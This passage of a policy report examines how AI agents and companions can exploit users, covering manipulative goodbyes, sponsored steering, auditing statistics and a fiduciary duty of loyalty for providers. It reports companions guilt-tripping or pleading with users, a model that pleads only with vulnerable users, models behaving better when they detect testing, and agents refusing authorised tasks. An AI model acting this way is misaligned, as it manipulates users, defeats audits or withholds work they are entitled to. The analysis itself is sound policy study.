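Suppose G is 0.2, v is 0.02 and k is 0.1. The guarantee then requires 50 purchases with five platforms and 200 with 20 platforms. If v doubles to 0.04, the guarantee no longer holds, however many purchases the user makes. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount does less damage than one that keeps changing the amount, because the agent can learn to discount a constant exaggeration.

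Users may gain or lose before they reach the guaranteed number. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the original platform's products are worth 0.5, one new platform's are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. If there are 20 platforms and all claim perfection, the user's first ten purchases are worth at most 0.15 on average. In the researchers' simulations of an artificial market, remembering past exaggeration left users better off than staying with their original platform. In a simulated market based on Amazon data, it helped, but users still did worse than if they had stayed with the original.

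In the model, the agent also learns exactly how good each purchase was. That assumption is plausible for groceries, which people buy often and can judge by eating them. It is much less plausible for Nora's blood pressure tablet, and she won't buy enough headphones in her lifetime to test many specialist shops. Sharing records between users might speed up learning, but in this model each agent keeps its own.

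### Agents owned by the user

Users could also have agents that no shop or platform controls. *Position: Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* argues that this requires public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work across services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting rivals out. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would also accept agents that serve a company, as long as users understand that they do.

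A user-owned agent could remove the provider's conflict of interest, but shops could still steer it. The agents in Liu's test had instructions to serve the user and no commercial reason to do otherwise, yet most failed more often than they succeeded. A user-owned agent may also negotiate badly.

Better procedures can help, but they seem to help stronger models more. Li and colleagues had agents establish what the user wanted before browsing and check their decision before buying. On a set of shopping tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate from 12% to 67%, but Qwen3.5-27B, a model that people can download and run themselves, reached only 4%. Extra training raised that to 23%. For now, someone like Nora who wants an agent she controls may have to accept one that shops less well.

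## Design rules and tests for AI products

Most people will probably keep using company-controlled agents, since those currently work better. Companies can still make exploitation harder by changing the product, for example by adding a button that exports a user's data, and by changing the rules they train their models to follow. Outsiders then need some way to tell whether the changes worked.

### Clean exits

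An agent with a clean exit accepts a goodbye the first time, and its app lets people cancel or delete their account without an argument, so users aren't pressured to stay once they have decided to leave. A provider could check each reply to a goodbye and replace any in which the agent pleads or teases, so that users don't have to resist a plea when they are tired. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a similar filter on the dating app Bumble, which detects and blurs nude images, then lets the recipient choose whether to look.

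In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people left much sooner after a plain farewell. This supports clean exits, but the experiment was too short to show whether clean exits make people less dependent.

A rule about farewells can also shift the pressure to another time. A companion that can't plead with Nora when she says goodbye at ten can bring up something fascinating at five to ten, or the app can send her a notification at ten past. Most people close a chatbot without saying goodbye, so the rule never applies to them.

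Ending a relationship for good is harder, because an AI companion never moves away or grows old. Knox and colleagues suggest the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, as a possible model. Tamagotchis died if their owners neglected them, which upset children, but some grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could offer a similarly happy ending to a user who wants to stop. The user should choose when it happens, because an ending scheduled by the provider would be one more change that the user had no say in.

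### Limits on claims of need

Some companions give users a reason to feel guilty about leaving. On Nika AI, once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry about how the conversation made it feel, according to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their talking to it. The user worried that it would curl up alone in a corner forever, and couldn't face talking to it for a day or so.

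A provider could train its agents not to claim they are lonely, hurt or afraid. This would make it harder to use guilt to keep someone talking or paying. A label reminding users that the companion is software would probably do much less, since Namvarpour and colleagues found guilt and grief even among teenagers who knew their companion was artificial.

The evidence for limiting an AI's claims to have feelings or needs is indirect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer models made people sadder when conversations ended, but those models also joked and showed interest in the user, so the trial can't isolate the effect of simulating emotion. A complete ban would also spoil a lot of fiction, because fictional characters have needs. A narrower rule could let a user ask for a needy character but stop the character from appealing to its needs when the user tries to leave, cancel or decline a purchase.

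### Break reminders

ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, which OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* presents as a way to keep use intentional and balanced. A reminder interrupts a habit and gives the user a chance to decide whether to go on, but it doesn't change the product's price, the advice it gives or how hard it is to leave.

Reminders also depend on the user wanting to stop, and the most attached users have the strongest reasons to carry on. Providers can easily weaken reminders by making the button for continuing larger than the one for stopping. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every evening may be very dependent without ever having a long session. A provider could test its reminders by showing them to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' total use, sleep and loneliness a month later. Counting clicks on "take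 a break" would be a poor test, because users might return five minutes later.

### Control over memory and data

User-controlled memory lets people see, correct and delete what an agent has stored about them. This limits what the provider can use to sell them things or gauge their attachment to the agent. It probably won't reduce that attachment much, since memory had no detectable effect on most measures in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

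Deleting something from an agent's memory doesn't necessarily delete it from the company's records, so a good control would make clear which it does. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which people struggled both to keep histories they valued and to remove sensitive things they had disclosed. Nora might want her companion to remember her husband's name but forget what she said about his drinking, and a single "clear memory" button would make her keep both or delete both.

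Data export makes it easier to leave an agent, so the provider can't overcharge as much. But an export helps only if a rival can read the file, and it can't transfer the old agent's manner of speaking. It also gives a second company a year of Nora's confidences, including things about her sister, who never agreed to share them. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend emotional as well as technical support for leaving, which seems right for the users who mourned Soulmate and wouldn't have wanted a copy of their companion elsewhere.

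### Notice before an agent changes

Notice of a change gives users time to rebuild a work routine, export their data or get used to the change. The provider can still go ahead, so notice reduces the harm of dependence without giving users much more power.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no changes to the API, the service through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, according to its release notes. As a compromise, then, a provider can withdraw a model from its main product but keep it running for people with a particular need for it. Few of the people who missed GPT-4o were developers, however, so most would have needed a simpler way to reach it.

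A rule that covered only retirements would be too narrow. According to the same notes, three days before GPT-4o was retired, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its replies "more measured and grounded in tone". The model kept its name but talked to people differently, and a change of that kind is what Replika's users had objected to in 2023. Few people would read notices of every small update, so providers could give notice only when they expect a change to alter how the agent relates to people. Urgent repairs should be exempt. For example, OpenAI should not have had to give two weeks' notice before reversing the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people.

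### Referral to other people

An agent can encourage users to talk to friends, family or a professional, so that they have other support if they want to stop relying on the agent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that guides people in distress towards such support. The published results assess ChatGPT's replies but don't show whether users act on the referrals.

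Referral is also easy to do badly. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an instruction telling Anthropic's model, Claude, to be especially careful not to let users become attached to it. One commenter objects that the instruction is worst for people who have no other relationships, and that training a model to keep its only contacts at a distance might teach it to be callous in general.

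In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith raise a similar worry about a rule of always recommending professional help when emotional topics come up. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help someone might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about that person. They prefer that Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. For Nora, "have you told your sister any of this?" would do more good than a helpline number.

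### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Both companies publish rules on reliance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) bars its models from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. The models may not flirt first or escalate emotional closeness. If a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, the model may offer to talk but shouldn't tell them how special they are or that it wishes it could hold them. If a user wants to drop all their friends, the model should sympathise and suggest that the user share their feelings with those friends.

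Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They want it to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to without feeling compelled.

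The two tests can give different answers. A housebound man with no friends might talk to an agent for four hours a day. If the agent doesn't weaken his wish for human company, this use passes OpenAI's test, but it may still fail Anthropic's if he wishes he spent the time painting. A woman who has happily given up on people, and stands by that decision after careful thought, raises a concern under OpenAI's test but perhaps not under Anthropic's. Anthropic's test gives more weight to people's own judgment, but dependence can affect that judgment, and the agent has to guess what someone would think when calmer.

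Anthropic's approach is also harder to audit. Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good judgment over strict rules, though they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. An auditor can tell from a transcript whether the model flirted first, but would have to ask Nora whether she would on reflection endorse her evenings with it.

The *Model Spec* forbids a model to pursue revenue or upgrades for OpenAI. In one example, a user on the free plan is short of cash and wondering whether to upgrade. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may well be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described this as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of that commitment depends heavily on who decides which time is beneficial.

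Companies that build on OpenAI's models can override some of these rules but not others. The rule on human relationships is a "root" rule, which no developer or user can override, so it should bind a companion app that runs on the same model. The ban on seeking revenue is also a root rule, but it covers revenue for companies that provide language models, so it doesn't stop a shop from telling the model to steer customers towards its own goods. One of OpenAI's examples includes such an instruction, and the *Model Spec* treats following it as correct. GPT-5.1 could therefore recommend the sponsored flight half the time in Wu and colleagues' tests without pursuing any revenue for OpenAI. Honesty is a default that a developer can explicitly switch off, although OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its usage policies.

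OpenAI gives developers so much freedom on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. That reasoning works for a recipe app, but much less well for a companion that users find painful to leave.

For delegated tasks, the *Model Spec* requires the user and the agent to agree on what the agent may do. An agent booking a trip to London, for instance, should first confirm the dates, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline. It must stop at the deadline and ask before going beyond what they agreed. This protects users from large surprises, but the agent can still buy a $1,350 flight when a $600 one would do.

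Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. OpenAI's rules usually describe the behaviour it expects zero to three months ahead. OpenAI also points out that the rules cover the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, monitoring and other features. An app could therefore double Nora's price even if its model said goodnight to her politely.

### Restrictions on minors

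Companies restrict their agents more tightly with children than with adults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released in September 2026, describes separate training for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18. With these users, the model isn't supposed to engage in romantic roleplay or offer itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor. ChatGPT also prompts teenagers to take breaks and gives parents some controls.

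Character.AI went further in November 2025 and ended open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. Other companies had been much laxer. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules had explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. When xAI released a sexually explicit companion in its Grok app, the app's iPhone version was reportedly rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

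All such rules depend on knowing who is a child. The language model that Namvarpour and colleagues used to find teenagers' Reddit posts was right about 95% of the posts it picked, but only by missing about a quarter of the posts it should have picked. A provider has more information than a single post, but it faces the same trade-off. A stricter system identifies more children but also mistakes more adults for children, and those adults may then have to hand over proof of age.

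A ban removes the risk of attachment most completely, but it also removes the comfort and social practice that some teenagers get from AI companions. Teenagers who are already attached lose their companion overnight, so a ban needs the same notice and support as when a companion is withdrawn for any other reason.

### What companies measure

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI promised more tests of behaviour that might affect users emotionally. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In this test, other AI models grade whether a model's replies in difficult conversations break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence.

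OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80% across its mental health categories. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of the tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance, but OpenAI found the largest gains in the categories for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

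These results compare how well models reply in hard cases. They can't measure how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the original tests from conversations that its existing models were handling poorly. They also don't measure whether fewer people became dependent.

OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have conversations related to mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, though this range isn't specific to emotional reliance. If it still held among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would mean roughly 840,000 to 1.8 million people a week. The range is far below the 10% of American adults who told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, mainly because wanting advice isn't a sign of illness. The percentage also depends heavily on the definition,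 since a provider can make it almost as small as it likes by raising the threshold for what counts.

OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests for its rules as a whole, in March 2026. The tests cover as many of the *Model Spec*'s statements as possible, with a few scenarios for each. Newer models comply more. OpenAI believes that most of this is real improvement and that a small part comes from judging old models by rules that didn't exist when the company trained them.

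OpenAI writes the rules, trains the model, chooses the test cases and grades the answers. This is a sensible way to find faults during development, but it can't settle whether the company is exploiting people. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells was done outside the companies, and two people read every reply. Human judges are slower than AI judges but less likely to share a blind spot with the model they are judging.

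### How many trials an audit needs

Flourish, the wellbeing companion in that audit, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. Its true rate of manipulative replies could still be above zero, because a rare behavior may not appear in a sample of that size.

If a companion manipulates people in a share p of its replies, the chance of seeing no manipulation in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

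Auditors usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For small p, this gives a simple rule:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For Flourish, the result is 3/200, or 1.5%. A user who says goodnight every evening could still get five or six manipulative replies a year. If a million people said goodnight on the same night, 15,000 could get one.

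| Trials with no manipulative reply | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor needs roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. This is still practical because a simulated user can repeat the goodbye as often as needed, and De Freitas and colleagues ran 1,200 trials.

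An auditor needs more trials if the AI judge misses some manipulative replies. If the judge notices only 80% of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.25% after 300 trials with nothing detected. The auditor would need about 375 trials to get the same limit as 300 trials with a judge that misses nothing. It is worth having people check some of the replies the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

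A bigger problem is that the result holds only for the kind of user and conversation tested. Suppose 2% of users are particularly vulnerable, and a companion has learned to plead with them at half of their goodbyes but never with anyone else. Its overall rate would be only 1%, and an audit that simulated no vulnerable users would miss the pleading entirely. Williams and colleagues' experiments produced a model with roughly this pattern, so an audit should run about 300 trials for each group it wants to protect. It should also cover different characters, since 300 goodbyes to one character are weak evidence about the thousands of others on the same app.

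The model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists such awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, and adds that a test that finds no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Auditors can make their simulated users more realistic or ask the provider for a sample of real farewells, shared with users' permission. An update can change how a model behaves, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

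### Harm that builds over months

Even a perfect audit of goodbyes would miss some of the most serious harm. Suppose Nora tells her AI companion one Tuesday that she is too tired for choir, and it replies that a quiet night in sounds lovely. Any judge would pass that reply. But if the companion says the same every Tuesday until spring, Nora may have stopped singing and lost touch with the other singers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most safety tests can't detect this harm because they score one reply at a time, and each reply may be fine.

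Auditors could simulate a whole year of conversation, but a simulated user has no real friendships or activities to give up. A better method is to give real people different versions of an agent and check how they are doing some time later, as Kirk and colleagues did in a month-long trial. However, such trials take longer than many models stay on the market. Providers already have records of long conversations and could check them for people whose use is becoming compulsive or who mention friends less and less.

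Software can detect some signs of overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether openly available language models could recognise 14 behaviours associated with it, judged against human readers' labels. The models did satisfactorily on 12 of them in at least one configuration. This is encouraging, but it slightly overstates what a provider could expect, because the provider would have to choose a configuration in advance and some of the behaviours came from very few users. The researchers had also removed 41 of the 155 transcripts by hand because they were roleplay. An automatic monitor that couldn't distinguish roleplay from real conversations might send concerned messages to people who were writing fiction.

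False alarms are a problem whenever the condition being monitored is rare. If 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, were in trouble, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people in trouble and 9,985 who weren't. Only about one flag in eight would be right. That hardly matters if a flag leads to a gentle question about how things are going, but if it leads to an employee reading the conversations or a message to someone's parents, thousands of people lose their privacy needlessly. This is a good reason to use the graduated responses that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, which become stronger only as the pattern does.

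OpenAI already combines some signals across conversations. The GPT-6 Astra report describes a safeguard called "safety context", which OpenAI tested on conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message may not reveal what someone intends. The same method could presumably detect growing dependence, but it requires the provider to keep and connect records of a user's worst moments.

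An exploitative provider would also want such a record. If a score identifies people who can't bring themselves to leave, a company could use it to decide whom to check on or whose price to double. The scores can also outlast the company's good intentions. According to Hong, the proposed sale of Character.AI in bankruptcy included the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged.

Providers can monitor for warning signs while collecting less data about users. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers to avoid sending the donated conversations to an outside AI company. A provider could go further by running the monitor on the user's phone, showing the result only to the user, and collecting only totals. It could keep a monthly count of warning signs and delete the messages it was based on. But a monitor that reports only to the user depends on the user to act,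 and someone who talks to a companion compulsively may well switch it off. User-controlled memory creates the same conflict between privacy and detecting harm. If Nora deletes everything she said in March, she protects her privacy but also erases the evidence that she stopped going to choir that month.

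## A duty of loyalty owed to users

A provider that monitors its users for signs of dependence can use the results to look after them or to charge them more. Trustees, doctors and lawyers have similar power over people who can't check their work. The law puts them under a *fiduciary duty*, a duty to act in the interest of the people who entrust their affairs to them.

Lange illustrates how strict this duty is with the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the trust ends up richer, because she had something to gain when she made the decision. If a breach required a bad result, the beneficiary would have to prove that an impartial trustee would have invested differently, which is very hard to do from outside.

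Users of AI agents have the same difficulty. Theories of exploitation differ on whether $20 a month was a fair price for Nora's companion. The answer matters less under a fiduciary duty, because a provider can breach that duty without overcharging or harming anyone.

### From information fiduciaries to AI agents

The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2014 that the law should treat companies such as Facebook and Google as *information fiduciaries*. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition, which covers any person or business that takes on special duties about information because of its relationship with someone. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) presented the idea as a way to protect privacy without violating the constitutional right to free speech. It soon attracted politicians of both parties. *Balkanization on Balkinization*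 (Pozen, 2019) reports that even Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg sounded supportive, which may suggest that he didn't expect it to be much of a burden.

Benthall and Shekman (2023) extend the proposal to AI in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the failure of "notice and consent", where a company publishes its terms and the user clicks to accept. Most people don't read the terms, and bargaining over them would take each user far too much effort, so an AI system with conflicting interests can take advantage of them. A duty of loyalty would protect even users who hadn't read the terms. Benthall and Shekman want designers to fit the duties to the setting, as the law already does. Health care, for example, involves confidentiality and informed consent, while a trustee must be impartial between beneficiaries. An agent planning a couple's holiday might similarly need to be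 impartial between the two people.

Other researchers start from the law of agency, which applies when one person (the *principal*) authorises another to act for them, as a homeowner authorises an estate agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes three problems that AI agents share with human agents. They may know things that the principal doesn't, their instructions leave some decisions to them, and they may serve someone else. Nora's flight booking had all three problems. Kolt also doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents.

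*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that Kolt offers no technical way to make agents loyal, and proposes using agency law to guide their training. Testing the result is difficult, partly because an agent can also fail its user by being too cautious. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of 47 scenarios, found that to avoid exceeding its authority, a model sometimes refused tasks the user had authorised.

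Making a model loyal doesn't settle who owes users the duty of loyalty. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the software can't owe it, because the law treats software as an instrument and software has no assets to pay damages. They want to put the duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. Existing agency law probably doesn't impose it on them, because it requires the principal to control the agent directly, and ChatGPT's users don't control OpenAI. They therefore treat agency law as a template for legislation.

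### How a provider becomes a fiduciary

Lange argues that many providers owe users a fiduciary duty because of how their relationship has developed. The argument begins with the provider's discretion, since it keeps making decisions after a user signs up that affect the user's time, attention, mental health and ability to make choices. The user is vulnerable to these decisions because they can't see how the provider makes them. Over months, the user also comes to rely on the provider's judgment as they confide more in the agent and adapt it to their habits.

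These conditions aren't enough by themselves, since employers have a lot of discretion over their employees' welfare but aren't normally their fiduciaries. Lange's final condition is an *undertaking*, an express or implied commitment to act in someone's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Lange argues that a provider makes such a commitment by designing a companion chatbot to express attentiveness, constancy and concern. Fiduciary law typically holds people to these undertakings even when their contracts deny them, so a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't release the provider.

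An undertaking is stronger when the provider built the product for support or sensitive advice, when the product invites users to disclose a lot, and when the provider designed it for long use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three tests if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and entrusts it with personal information. Its provider then owes the same duties as a companion's provider, but those duties are less demanding.

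The undertaking is the most doubtful step in the argument. A good waiter is also attentive, but nobody expects him to steer diners away from the expensive wine. The argument works well for Nora's companion, which the provider sells as someone who cares about her. It is weaker for a booking site's assistant, which a customer might reasonably regard as shop staff. A provider could also escape some of its obligations by making its agent colder, though that might not be a bad outcome given the evidence on warmth and attachment.

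### The four duties

Lange divides the provider's obligations into four duties, each with its own measures.

| Duty | What the provider owes users | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests, or a third party's, above theirs | Separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what affects users; independent review of training; records of the reasons for decisions; named people who are accountable |
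| Care | To find out about harm and respond competently | Monitoring across all users for slow-building harm; thresholds based on users' interests; written plans for stepping in; outside review |
| Candour | To tell them what they need to know to protect themselves | No promises from the agent that the provider won't keep; advance notice of changes, with reasons; portable histories; time to leave |
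| Good faith | To change the agent only for purposes consistent with the relationship | Review of major changes; extra justification for changes made for users' own good; optional settings; a say for users where feasible; reasons kept on file |

Loyalty depends on what the provider optimises. Training on signals that track users' real benefit creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores measure this benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the provider knows the scores are misleading but leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

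A provider breaches the duty of care if it could have detected a pattern of harm but didn't look, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. If the provider says that monitoring would be too expensive, Lange wants outsiders with no commercial ties to check its figures and be free to publish their findings. A provider may limit what it can see in order to protect privacy, but not to avoid finding out about harm. Either motive can produce the same system, so a reviewer would have to rely on records of why the provider chose it. Lange accepts that monitoring gives the provider more power over users.

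The duty of **candour** applies from the first conversation. If a companion tells Nora that it will always be there, and its provider has made no plan to keep it running, the provider has misled her. A warning at sign-up isn't enough, because users who have read that an agent tends to flatter people will forget, or assume that this particular compliment is sincere. Providers should also tell users about later changes. Lange cites research by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed Replika update.

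**Good faith** covers changes that the other duties would allow. Suppose a provider decides that its assistant should push back more, expects engagement to fall as a result, and tells everyone in advance. The provider isn't being selfish or secretive. Lange still objects, because users signed up for an assistant, not the provider's idea of a good life. Lange compares the provider to a competent trustee who picks investments to suit her own ideology.

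This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Lange also treats flattery as a breach of candour, so a provider with a flattering model seems obliged to correct it, even for users who like it as it is. Lange allows changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse, but much sycophancy is too mild to qualify. Optional settings would let people keep the flattery, which would satisfy good faith but compromise candour.

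### Eliminating, neutralising or stopping

Fiduciary law sets a fixed order of steps for handling a conflict of interest. A fiduciary who can eliminate the conflict must do so. If that is impossible, they must keep it from influencing their judgment. If they can't do that either, they must stop the conflicted activity. A financial adviser who earns commissions, for instance, could switch to a flat fee, let someone without a commission choose the products, or stop advising on products that pay commissions.

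Lange's loyalty measures only neutralise the conflict of interest. The company still profits from engagement, but the people who design the agent are supposed to disregard that profit. This is harder for an AI provider than for the adviser, whose commission is at least separate from the advice. When a provider trains a model on engagement, the conflict helps to shape the replies. Lange concludes that if engineers can't keep the conflict out of the replies, the provider must stop. The most sensible reading is that it must stop training on engagement, though it could still offer an agent.

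### A warmer persona

Suppose a provider tests a warmer persona by giving it to a random half of its 20,000 subscribers, who each pay $10 a month. After three months, 76% of that half renew, compared with 70% of the others. But 9% of that half say they would find it very hard to stop using the product, compared with 6% of the others. The warmer persona therefore brings in an extra $6,000 a month and makes an extra 300 people very reliant on the product, so the provider gains $20 a month for each of them.

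The provider will have an interest in renewals as long as it sells subscriptions, but it can remove part of the conflict by not tying designers' pay to renewals and not training the persona on them. To neutralise the rest, it could give the decision to a separate team that sees figures on reliance, loneliness and time with friends but not on renewals, and that records its reasons for an outside reviewer. A useful check is to ask whether the choice would be the same if the warmer persona had lost the company 600 subscribers.

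The team should probably not make the warmer persona the default, since warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased attachment but not wellbeing. Offering it as an option would be easier to defend. The duty of care would require the provider to check how the people who chose it were doing, since the loneliest users might be the most eager for it. Candour would require the provider to tell them what the test had found about reliance, and good faith would require it to let everyone else keep the persona they had. If the provider had created the warmer persona by training on renewals, hiding the renewal figures from the team would come too late to keep them from shaping the persona, and the provider should discard that version.

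The theory is clear about who should decide and what they should know. It gives less guidance on how to weigh 300 very reliant people against thousands who simply enjoy the warmer persona, and Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

Lange is also unclear about how strict the duty of loyalty is. One passage treats a conflict of interest as a breach in itself, which would put every subscription business in breach. Another bars the provider from acting on commercial factors only where doing so "exclusively" trades users' interests against its own. A provider could get round that by pointing to any small benefit to users, such as a better mood after each conversation. A workable rule would let the provider profit from a decision as long as profit wasn't one of the reasons for it. Even a separate team making the decision might not meet that rule, because it would still work for the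 same company and could guess that warmer agents sell better.

### Shareholders, enforcement and stronger rules

Khan and Pozen (2019), the best-known critics of information fiduciaries, wrote *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* about social media and search companies, but most of their criticism also applies to AI providers. They argue that treating companies as information fiduciaries would solve only a small fraction of the problems, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, the principles of fiduciary law, or both (quoted in LPE Project, *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*).

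The objection about shareholders is weaker against a statute than against a voluntary code. Directors can't have a company break the law for profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Lange's measures, however, would be voluntary, so a director who gave up $6,000 a month on ethical grounds would have a harder time explaining it to investors.

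Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company can be loyal to people when it makes its money by watching them and selling access to them. Lange replies that the theory covers only long relationships with AI agents, not digital platforms in general. The narrower scope helps, because a companion invites trust in a way that a search engine doesn't. But the company's conflict of interest remains, and Lange considers it harder to neutralise in AI than in finance or medicine.

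Enforcement is a more serious problem. When an agent books an overpriced flight, the customer rarely finds out, and few people would sue over $750. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that lawsuits by users wouldn't be enough even if a statute allowed them. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The records and outside reviewers that Lange proposes would make breaches easier to find, but Lange admits that a company could adopt these measures for show and leave the conflict in place. Some companies probably would do so without a regulator.

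Khan and Pozen's last worry is that talk of loyalty makes people complacent and leads them to give up on stronger regulation. Lange presents the theory as a complement to regulation and competition policy. That is a reasonable intention, but a busy legislature could still pass a vague duty and do nothing more.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, proposes stronger rules. It would forbid providers from using chats to choose or tailor advertisements, and would make them liable for injuries their chatbots cause even if they had taken all reasonable care. A regulator could enforce these rules without examining anyone's motives. But a list of bans covers only what its drafters thought of, and would probably not cover a slightly warmer persona that injures nobody. A general duty of loyalty could cover that case, so there is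 a good argument for having both.

A duty of loyalty doesn't have to displace other rules. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft in Congress, would require agents not to gain at the user's expense, but it would also flatly ban using the user's data for advertising and make large platforms open themselves to outside agents.

### Whether users could sign the duty away

Some legal scholars regard fiduciary duties as merely default contract terms. On this view, which Lange attributes to Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), the law fills in what the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute, and says it is enough that the provider's duties go beyond the terms the parties actually agreed to.

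That reply overlooks that parties can usually change a default. If the duty of loyalty were a default, a provider could remove it with a paragraph that Nora would accept without reading. Lange's claim that design can bind a provider despite its written terms would prevent this, but a contract theorist would likely dispute that claim. Warner's draft avoids the problem by stating that neither contract terms nor user consent can waive the duties.

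The contract view is right that a duty nobody can waive limits choice, since some well-informed users would accept advertising based on their data in return for a free agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the bill to put pressure on advertising models and push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees, which could exclude people who can't afford them. A compromise would be to let users waive specific protections after a clear, separate request, but never the whole duty.

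### Models that users run themselves

Lange's theory assumes a provider that hosts the agent, so it doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers. Duties to watch for harm or give notice of updates make little sense for a company that can't monitor or change the user's copy.

But the company chose how to train the model. If it had taught the model to favour certain brands before releasing it, users would be relying on judgment shaped by a conflict of interest they couldn't see. If duties follow control, as Lange holds, the original company could still owe users a duty of loyalty over training but lose its other duties.

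Warner's draft, more strangely, counts a user who operates their own agent as a provider. Nora would have to register with the FTC before the agent she runs at home could use a large platform's special interface, and she would then owe the duties to herself. This is presumably meant to give such users the same access as everyone else, but the company that trained the model would probably owe her nothing under the bill.

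### Whether the law imposes the duty yet

No American court or statute appears to have imposed a general duty of loyalty on AI providers. An older LPE Project post, *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, observed that no court had identified an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. In August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues still thought the common law was unlikely to create the duty. But professionals who are already fiduciaries, such as doctors, still owe their existing duties when they use an AI agent.

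The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot relied on claims such as wrongful death and violation of Florida's consumer protection law, not on a duty of loyalty. A mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

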